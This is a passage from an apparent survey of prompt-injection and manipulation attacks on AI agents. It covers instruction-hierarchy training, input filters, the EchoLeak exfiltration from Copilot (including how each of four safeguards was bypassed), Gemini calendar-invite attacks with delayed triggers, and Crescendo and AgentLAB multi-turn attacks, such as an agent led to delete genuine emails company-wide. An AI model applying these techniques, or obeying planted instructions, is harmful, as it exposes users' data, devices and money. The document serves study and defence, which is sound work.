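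The service mattered even more than the model or the family. Attacks on the airline succeeded about 56% of the time and attacks on the hotel about 28%, compared with 2% to 6% for the rental site, the healthcare portal and the marketplace. The standing instructions may explain part of this difference. The airline's and hotel's instructions let the agent offer goodwill "within caps" but never stated the caps, so the model had no limit to enforce. The three safest services had no goodwill clause. But the clause can't fully explain the difference, because the bank and the car dealer also had one and their rates were only 13% to 17%. The attack messages also differed between services.

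Zhang's figures measure how readily an agent concedes rather than how much money is lost. The agents had no tools, and a promise to do something counted as success even if the agent lacked the power to do it. The judges also scored how fully a reply granted the request, not whether granting it broke a rule. These choices could make the rates too high, but the rates could also be too low, because a real customer can keep arguing after the first refusal.

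### Training models to rank instructions by source

The main defence inside the model is training it to rank instructions by where they come from. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in April 2024 and tried it on a version of GPT-3.5. The model learns to check whether a lower-ranked instruction fits the aims of the higher-ranked ones. Willison (2024) noted that the researchers did not want models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, since some are harmless and refusing them would serve users badly.

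The original ranking put the system message first, the user second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. In that scheme, the company that provides the model writes the system message, and the operator who builds an application on the model writes the developer message.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then:

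- B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response satisfies both;
- B_i = B_{i−1}, if none does.

If the operator forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. Applied literally, the formula would also make the model ignore anything else the user asked for in the same message. The 2025 paper *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* instead trains models to reject the conflicting part and help with the rest.

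The rule only applies when instructions conflict. If the airline's instructions don't specify who qualifies for a waiver, a customer's request for one doesn't conflict with them, and the model may grant it. The ranks are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods tie authority to a few role labels that developers fix during training. A supervisor and a customer who type into the same box therefore get the same rank.

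Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the ranking using tasks that each contain a high-ranked instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranked message and a short program that checks the response. A second model fills the space with an attack, tries it on the model in training and uses the result to revise it. The model in training receives a reward when its response still obeys the higher-ranked instruction.

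A model could earn that reward by refusing anything that mentions a password. The team therefore added harmless requests that only look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

They then hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini as it was before and after this training. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers, who could refine their attempts as they went, broke 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although only 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model worked. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

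### Results for newer models

OpenAI has since scaled up this kind of training. It trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models together, rewarding GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

An early version of GPT-Red found a way to forge the model's private reasoning, much as Ye and colleagues did in their role experiments. OpenAI reports that such forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10% limit is far above the 0.05% average, so some attacks may succeed more often than the average suggests.

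OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a defence success rate of 99.99% against direct injection, or about one failure in 10,000, and 99.79% against injections in outside content. In November, the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* for the next models in the series.

These are very large gains, but OpenAI tested its models with automated attackers from the same programme that supplied their training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the percentages in the earlier results describe attempts in the company's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. OpenAI defines direct injection as an attempt to override higher-ranked instructions. A customer who lies about a cancelled flight isn't trying to override any instructions, so these tests only partly cover the customer-service problem.

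*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations from several developers, mostly older than GPT-5.6, on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Many of the conflicts were mundane, such as a user asking for a word that the system prompt bans. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time.

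Models that did well at one level did not always do well at the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the user challenged the system prompt but 61.2% when a tool result challenged the user. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the second test, scoring 93.1% on the first and 100% on the second.

The kind of rule also mattered. The models obeyed 89.5% of the time when the system prompt banned one tool, but only 53.2% of the time when it banned all tools. An operator who wants an agent to take no action should therefore remove its tools rather than tell it not to use them. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore override attempts also helped, raising average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on 99 matched scenarios.

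### When an honest user pastes someone else's text

Suppose an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks the office assistant to draft a reply. The employee hasn't noticed that the email contains an instruction to include confidential prices. The employee is honest and the attacker is whoever wrote the email, but the instruction arrives inside the user's message and has the same authority as the user's own request.

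This belongs with external-channel injection because the adversary is someone other than the user, who is one of the victims. But the defences for that channel may miss it. A scanner that checks tool results never receives the text, and a model that ranks users above tools has no basis for ranking the pasted line below the employee's own words.

*Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, raised a similar objection soon after OpenAI introduced the ranking. It points out that developers also place untrusted data inside user or system messages. OpenAI advised enclosing such data in quotation marks or other symbols, which the post says does not stop injection.

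Treating all pasted text as data would fail, as it does with email, because users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in the text. An employee may paste a setup guide for the assistant to carry out, or only to translate. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data.

The software could let users mark pasted text and give it a lower-ranked label. The label might help only a little, since Ye and colleagues found that relabelling a user's words as tool output hardly changed how four open models represented them. Marking the text would at least let a filter inspect it separately from the request.

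### Input filters

An input filter is a separate program that reads a message before the agent does and blocks it if it looks like an attack. The user's input is the easiest place to apply one. The user's messages all pass through a single point that the operator controls, they arrive before the agent has done anything, and a user can rephrase a message that the filter wrongly blocks. For a chatbot without tools or documents, the user's input is also the only route to cover. Tool results are harder to filter because they arrive in the middle of a task, often in bulk, and nobody is there to rephrase them.

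Ying and colleagues tested two filters against direct attacks on an agent running GPT-4o. The first, a public detector from ProtectAI, made almost no difference. Across seven wordings of the attack, success rates were 82% to 97% with the filter and 83% to 97% without it. The test may be unusually hard for such a filter because the injected tasks were harmless language exercises.

The second filter, DataSentinel, cut the success rate to less than 4%, but the agent then completed almost none of the legitimate tasks in the attacked messages. This is partly because the test put both a real task and an injected one in each message and ended the session when an injection was detected. Blocking the whole message does little harm if the sender is a fraudster, but an honest employee who pasted a bad email loses the work they asked for.

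Developers' statements about their own filters are often harder to assess. OpenAI writes that classifiers and other safeguards in its products make it "much more difficult" for users to jailbreak its models. The accompanying jailbreak tests were run without those safeguards, so they do not measure the safeguards' effect.

Some direct evidence supports checking the agent's reply instead of the user's message. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor that looked for replies that violated the ranking, their paid attackers broke 7.1% of tasks (19 of 268) instead of 11.7% (31 of 265). The difference is small enough that chance could account for it.

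## Injection through email, calendar invites, documents and tool results

An attacker who cannot type into an agent's input box may still be able to place an attack in content the agent reads while working for someone else. This is external-channel injection, widely called indirect prompt injection. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of it, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the idea.

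Attacks of this kind usually follow five steps:

1. The adversary writes an instruction into an email, an invitation, a document, a web page or another source.
2. An honest user makes an ordinary request, such as asking what is in the calendar.
3. The agent retrieves the adversary's text along with everything else, and it enters the context.
4. The model treats the text as an instruction and changes its plan.
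5. The agent carries out the new plan with the user's permissions.

The attacker only has to write the text. They usually never see the agent's reply, so they can't keep arguing after a refusal as a dishonest customer can, but they can easily send the same text to thousands of people. Checking what the user is allowed to do, which is so important against direct injection, does little here because employees may read and forward their own mail, and the agent is acting on their behalf.

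### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone outside can put text in an employee's mailbox by sending an email. The research team Aim Labs used this to build EchoLeak, an attack that Ravia (2025) describes step by step in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed no account with the victim's organisation and could start the attack with a single email.

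Sending the email did not make Copilot read it, because Copilot reads only what it retrieves for a particular question. Ravia assumes that it searches by meaning, as many such systems do. In that kind of search, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same with the user's question. The system then retrieves the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. For a question q and a passage d, the usual measure is

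cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. A short email about one subject has one vector, so only questions near that subject will retrieve it.

Aim Labs got around this with a long email. A search system splits a long email into chunks and represents each chunk with its own vector. The email looked like a collection of office guides on topics like onboarding new staff and taking leave, and each guide contained the same malicious instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

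Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. They do have to ask Copilot about something close enough to the topic of one of the guides, but such questions are common in an office.

The instructions directed the reader to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. Four safeguards should have prevented or exposed the theft.

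| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | To keep injected text away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | To delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link |
| List of approved image sources | To stop the browser contacting other sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |
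| Source references | To show the employee where an answer came from | The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The attack used an image to send the data out. A browser loads an image by requesting its address, which can contain data. Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained the stolen text, and the browser requested that address as soon as it displayed the answer. The request went to the approved Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar path through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it would have worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

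The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not directly take files that Copilot had not retrieved.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and the findings came out on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, and it had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes Microsoft's advisory, which describes "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own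 servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Some of these faults have precise fixes. An engineer can update a filter to recognise another link format or remove a service from an approved list. The classifier is much harder to fix, because the email read like instructions from one person to another, as many office emails do. Aim Labs also found several attack chains and other vulnerabilities, so closing one path would not have been enough.

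Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can access private data, reads text from attackers, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An email assistant can hardly work without private data or incoming messages, so the natural place to intervene is its ability to send data out.

Ravia diagnoses an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data from elsewhere in its context. On this view, a defence should look for these violations rather than for text that resembles an injection. Aim Labs has an interest in this idea because it has built a defence on it, but the argument fits what happened to the classifier.

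But a strict ban on such crossings would block ordinary work. If a customer emails to ask for the current price list, an assistant drafting the reply has to use internal data in response to an outsider's message. The defence still has to determine which data each person may receive.

### Calendar invitations and Google's assistants

Blocking outbound data prevents data theft, but an agent that controls physical devices can do harm without sending data anywhere. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this in early 2025 on three products built on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts.

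Most of their attacks began with a calendar invitation that had malicious instructions in its title. Others used an email's subject line or a shared document. The attacker needed ordinary equipment and the victim's email address. The instructions took effect after the victim asked the assistant a routine question, such as what events were coming up.

Google had designed the assistants to limit this kind of damage. A main model, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator may start another agent, and each agent's context stays private. So an instruction in a calendar event could not make the calendar agent switch on a boiler. But the calendar agent returned the event titles, including the instruction, to the orchestrator.

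The attackers then used a delayed trigger of the kind Brodt and colleagues describe. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". When the victim heard their schedule and thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the home agent, which opened the windows. The harmful call therefore came immediately after a message from the real user.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios in five classes and rate the risk of each.

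| Class | What the attack affects | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
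| Automatic agent invocation | The tools of another agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on an Android phone | Streaming video of the user (critical), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), finding the user's location (high), downloading a file (medium) |

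The evidence for these 14 cases is uneven. For three of them, the paper argues from related results: the phishing case extends the spam demonstration, the worm extends the email theft, and the disinformation case relies on an earlier blog post by another researcher. The paper describes the attacks on windows, the boiler and Zoom video calls as separate experiments.

The study's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. That matches 11 of 15 threats rather than 10 of 14, which would be 71%, so the team probably counted the video attack twice, once for the calendar version and once for the email version. This small difference matters less than the rating method.

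Each rating combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. The likelihood score L is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker:

L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6.

Most of the attacks scored (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". L measures how easy an attack is, so an easy attack that nobody attempts would score just as high.

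The team reported its findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to verify the fixes. In its statement, Google also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against live products.

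Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain under defences they proposed. These defences isolate each agent's context, check inputs and outputs for things such as attempts to call another agent, and limit chains of tool calls. They also restrict what the assistant can do after reading outside data, and compare its behaviour with and without that data. With all of them in place, six threats would fall to medium risk, four to low and four to very low.

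That reassessment is a judgement, because the team did not attack a system with those defences. The team assumed that an attacker would now need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood becomes (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2.

If any one of those scores were one point higher, for instance because a computing graduate could carry out the attack, L would be 1.33. The attacks would then count as "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high. The defences may well work, but the estimate is only weak evidence that they do.

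### Who can write to a channel and what makes the agent read it

An attacker can put the same instruction in a calendar invitation or an email, but faces different obstacles in getting an agent to read it. The attacker has to be able to write to the channel, and something has to make the agent check it.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What makes the agent read it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who knows the address | A request about mail, or a question that matches the email's subject |
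| Calendar | Anyone, known senders, or only people whose invitations the user accepts, depending on settings | A request about upcoming events |
| Shared files | Anyone who can share a file with the user | A request about recent files or a particular file |
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose messages, files or pages the system indexes | A question close in meaning to the attacker's passage |
| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers and anyone who can post there | A search, or a visit during a browsing task |
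| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | The agent's own call to the tool |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Usually the start of a task, before the agent has chosen a tool |

Calendar settings can block invitations from strangers, but they do less against people the victim knows. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is. They also point out that Google warns users about accepting invitations only from known senders, because this setting may reveal to a sender that they are not in the user's contacts. That may lead some users to return to the more open setting.

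An injection in a shared file depends on a less common user request than one in an email or calendar invite. The team scores asking about recent documents as a special interaction, and asking about email or upcoming events as a routine one. Attackers can reach the same person either way, but they may wait longer for the file to enter the agent's context.

Some systems process messages without waiting for the user to ask. Apple Intelligence, for example, summarises notifications when messages arrive. Nassi and colleagues expect attacks on such features to need no request from the user. An operator who automates a morning briefing or an inbox summary therefore makes an attack easier, even if no one new can write to those channels.

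Web pages let an attacker reach many people but give less control over who the victims are. Anthropic says that pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts can all carry malicious instructions. It also notes that a browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, which gives an attacker who influences it many possible actions. Nassi and colleagues describe a possible "digital mine", a false restaurant listing on an online map whose name contains instructions. It would affect anyone who asked an assistant about nearby restaurants.

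Tool descriptions are harder for a stranger to change, but an agent may read them in every task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) includes malicious tool specifications and responses among the ways to inject instructions through protocols such as MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. An operator can review a description before installing a tool, but has to review it again whenever the supplier changes the text.

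An agent usually receives emails, calendar entries, files, retrieved documents and web pages as tool results, so a single check on everything that tools return could cover most of the routes in the table. It would not cover tool descriptions, which the software adds separately, or an email that an employee pastes into the chat. Messages from other agents may also need a separate check.

The check also has to cover every part of an item. The Gemini attacks used event titles and email subject lines, so a scanner that examined only message bodies would have missed them. Li and colleagues add that attackers can embed instructions in images and audio for models that process them, and a text-only scanner would miss those too.

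### When a service provider redirects a proactive agent

A hotel owner who wants bookings may use the hotel's web page to attack a visitor's agent, without wanting to steal anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined this problem for proactive agents, which make suggestions without waiting for a request each time.

In this setting, the provider chooses a target, such as its own product, and can write only the content attached to that target. It can't change the public facts about any product, alter the agent's tools or see the user's private information. It doesn't need that information, because it can write general instructions to recommend the product and explain why it suits the user, and the agent fills in the personal details from what it knows.

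Wang and colleagues divide those instructions into three parts. Target control keeps the provider's product at the centre of the comparison. Private binding gets the agent to connect the user's needs or history with real features of the product. Prospective support gets the agent to offer help that makes the product easier to adopt, such as preparing a setup checklist. None of the three parts requires a false statement or an unauthorised tool call.

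The team tested the attack with GPT-5 as the assistant and six language model configurations as the user, one of which was also GPT-5. The tasks covered shopping, travel, software and research, and organisational decisions. Each of the 24 task families had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, making 144 cases per condition. In every case, the user could choose among three options, and the provider's target met the user's essential requirements.

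The difficulty level determined how the target compared with its rivals. The target was stronger in a third of the cases, involved trade-offs in another third, and was weaker in quality and cost in the rest. An attack succeeded only if the simulated user explicitly chose the target, so vague interest did not count.

Each case ran once with neutral provider content and once with the full set of instructions, with everything else unchanged. The attack raised the rate at which users chose the target in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. Averaged over the six user models, the increase was 77.4 percentage points in the PARE environment, 47.0 in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim. The three environments give the agent context in different ways. The TGL results also include cases where the agent doesn't wake up to make a suggestion, which limits how large the increase can be there.

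In controlled replays of the proposals, a correct link between the product and the user mattered more than extra detail about the proposal. The assistant's legitimate access to personal information makes the attack persuasive, even though the provider never receives that information.

The case fits the working definition of goal hijack because the provider has no authority to set the agent's objective, yet the agent promotes the provider's product while acting as the user's assistant. The user still makes the final decision, but bases it on advice the provider has steered. A check for false statements, stolen data or forbidden actions would find nothing wrong.

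These increases come from simulated users, and real customers could be more sceptical or more trusting. The main results also come from one assistant model, and the team adapted known injection templates without trying to evade defences. A newer model or a good filter might reject many of the same instructions. Some successful attacks left the user no worse off because the target was the best option. The cases with weaker targets are closer to ordinary harm, since the user ends up with a worse or more expensive choice.

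### How well recent models resist

EchoLeak worked against a version of Copilot that ran GPT-4, the Gemini attacks worked against products from early 2025, and the provider study used GPT-5. Newer models are much better at resisting injected instructions, although they still have more trouble with attacks in outside content than with direct attacks.

In OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but TechRepublic reports a failure rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content the agent processed. The other two versions, Terra and Luna, had failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for hidden instructions. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel.

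OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the September model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still fails on 0.21% of injections in outside content, 21 times its failure rate on direct injections.

If 0.21% of attempts succeeded in real use, an attacker who emailed 10,000 people who use such an agent would expect about 21 successes. Real attackers may be less skilled than OpenAI's automated one, and products have other safeguards, so the figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

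In February 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, attacks were much more likely to succeed when attackers could make repeated attempts. A single attack on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. Five months later, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in only 1 of 14 screen scenarios against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. If the scenarios were the same, that is a very large improvement.

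The coding results are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Later, Digital Applied (2026) reported success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 under adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario, and the rate for Opus 5 was 0.56%. A stronger automated attacker or harder scenarios seem a likelier explanation for the higher rates than a decline in coding agents' security after February, given how much better Opus 5 did on screen tasks. Comparing system cards from different months can therefore misrepresent progress.

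Tests by an outside company allow a fairer comparison between models. On an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The figures were 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

An earlier test by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute compared 14 models, allowing up to 100 attack attempts. hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports attack success rates after 100 attempts of 4.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% for Gemini models. The Gemini models tested predate Gemini 4, but agents built on models available at the same time could still differ widely in their vulnerability to the same attack.

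The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the trials were independent, this result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (1 − 0.05^(1/n), with n = 129). That limit also assumes the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do. They were not, and a new kind of attack could do better than any in the test.

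The rates above are for earlier models. Since these tests, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in the same month. The system card for Fable 5.2 again includes a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

A model with a good overall safety record still needs to be tested for injection. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, the result is evidence that a model which refuses harmful requests may still follow planted instructions, but not that two injection tests would rank models differently.

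Individual researchers also keep finding attacks that work. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes ten experiments from July 2026, which showed that tool results could divert Fable 5 from summarising a code repository to running untrusted code. The model sometimes refused, and safety classifiers sometimes intervened.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

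Aim Labs and the Gemini team attacked these products to report the flaws. According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak maliciously, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to check because the final version of the attack would have sent the stolen data through its own Teams service.

Nassi and colleagues argue that companies have used the small number of known attacks as a reason to rate the risk as low. They say companies also assumed that attackers needed specialist skills, expensive equipment or inside access to the model, but the researchers' own attacks needed none of these. This is a good argument that such attacks were feasible in early 2025, but it doesn't show how many people were attempting them.

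Successful attacks can also be hard to notice. The public contest that Dziemian describes covered 41 scenarios involving text-based tools, coding and computer use. In each, an attacker had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Most products record the agent's tool calls, but the records are long, and few users are likely to read them after receiving the summary they asked for.

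Attacks are harder to count when their harm is harder to notice. A stolen file may turn up somewhere, and a homeowner may find a window open. But a traveller whose agent recommended a slightly worse hotel would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack, and the hotel's instructions to agents might stay on its web page, where the next visitor's agent could read them.

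## Manipulation spread over many turns

In multi-turn manipulation, an attacker redirects the agent over several messages or steps. Each looks harmless alone and none states the attacker's goal, but together they achieve it. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical pattern. The agent first retrieves or transforms information, which its rules permit, and only later uses it for something harmful, such as redirecting a payment.

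Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. Let g(t_i) be the risk score a filter gives to turn t_i when it reads that turn alone, and let τ be the score at which it blocks. A session counts as multi-turn manipulation if:

- the session as a whole breaks the policy;
- max g(t_i) < τ, so the filter passes every turn;
- some other scoring function G, which also reads the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ at some point.

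Whether an attack meets the definition depends on the filter, since a better one might catch the third message by itself. The definition also leaves out attacks that no detector could find even with the full history, although these would be the most dangerous.

A hostile user can manipulate an agent gradually, choosing each message after reading the agent's last reply. An outsider can plant text in several of the tool results that an agent reads during a long task for someone else. If the user is honest, a monitor can check each action against the original request. A hostile user's request can't be relied on for this check because it is part of the attack, as in any direct injection.

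Goal drift can look much the same in the logs as manipulation over many turns, but it has no adversary behind it, so blocking a sender won't fix it. An auditor can tell the two apart by tracing the new goal back to its source.

### Crescendo

Crescendo, a 2024 jailbreak, is a simple form of gradual persuasion because its targets were chatbots that only produced content. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the attacker starts with a general question related to the forbidden topic. In each later message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers to the model's last reply, for example by asking it to expand on the second item in a list. The attacker's messages need hardly any objectionable words, because the content they refer to is already in the model's replies.

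The team compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They suggest it works because language models follow patterns and give more weight to recent text, especially text they generated.

The Crescendo paper reports manual tests of ten forbidden tasks on seven models, all now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each task was tried up to four times on each model. When a model refused, the testers usually edited the message and sent it again. Crescendo succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, although in two of them a filter on Google's public service caught the finished text.

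Defences that stop single-message attacks do not necessarily stop Crescendo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier work, a variety of unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, as scored by a model whose verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of success.

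Each of those Crescendo attacks could use ten turns and back up ten times after a refusal, so part of the gap may come from the extra tries. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues that found multi-turn jailbreaks roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also cites evidence that attackers can compress multi-turn attacks into one prompt.

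Other studies find that splitting a request across turns has a large effect. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that models which looked robust to a single message complied much more when a simulated user divided the same aim across turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents with tools and found that a simulated hostile user got up to 107.1% more of an illicit task done than a single prompt did. Both studies compare a whole conversation with one prompt, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from retrying. This matters to operators because a limit on repeated attempts would stop an attacker who keeps retrying after refusals, but not one who splits the request so that the agent never refuses.

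### AgentLAB's attacks on agents

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed test of these attacks on agents in *AgentLAB*. Their benchmark covers five kinds of attack and has 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces, a bank and an online shop. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when acting as a monitor.

| Attack | Attacker | Method | Maximum turns |
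|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | Persuade the agent to do a task it would refuse if asked directly | 7 |
| Tool chaining | User | Split the task into tool calls that each look harmless | 20 |
| Objective drifting | Outsider | Plant text that gradually changes what the agent tries to achieve | 15 |
| Task injection | Outsider | Add a harmful task, joined to the user's task by plausible steps | 5 |
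| Memory poisoning | Outsider | Plant false user preferences in the agent's long-term memory | 12 |

Several language models run each attack together. A planner analyzes the harmful task and designs a strategy, which may include a false identity and a reason for the request. An attacker model whose safety training has been removed writes the messages and revises them after reading the agent's replies. A judge checks whether the agent has completed the task. For tool chaining, a verifier also checks that the planned tool calls work in the environment.

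In one example of intent hijacking, the user poses as an internal auditor. The user first asks for a summary of the company's correspondence with suppliers, then for a memo about fraudulent email, then for a standard rule to filter it. In the fourth message, the user proposes applying the rule to every mailbox. After the fifth, the agent applies it to past emails too, deleting genuine payment reminders across the company. The last request is drastic enough that a filter reading only that message might well flag it, but the earlier messages make it look like the natural end of an audit.

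Objective drifting can be harder to see. Jiang and colleagues told a shopping agent to keep costs down, then planted claims about quality in search results and product pages. When asked for a particular kind of T-shirt, the agent paid $13.71 without the planted text and $49.99 with it.

Task injection uses steps that connect the user's request to the attacker's. An agent adding a calendar event has no reason to email a stranger, but it might search the mailbox, and the search result can then give it a reason to send that email.

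The table shows attack success rates in percent. For GPT-5.1, it uses 60.2%, the average of the model's five rates, instead of the published overall figure of 69.9%.

| Model | Average | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.5 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
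| Llama 3.1 | 66.5 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.2 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but failed 73.3% of the tool-chaining tests. Resistance to planted instructions evidently doesn't carry over to a user who asks for one reasonable-looking action at a time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's training taught it to resist persuasion, and tool chaining involves very little persuasion.

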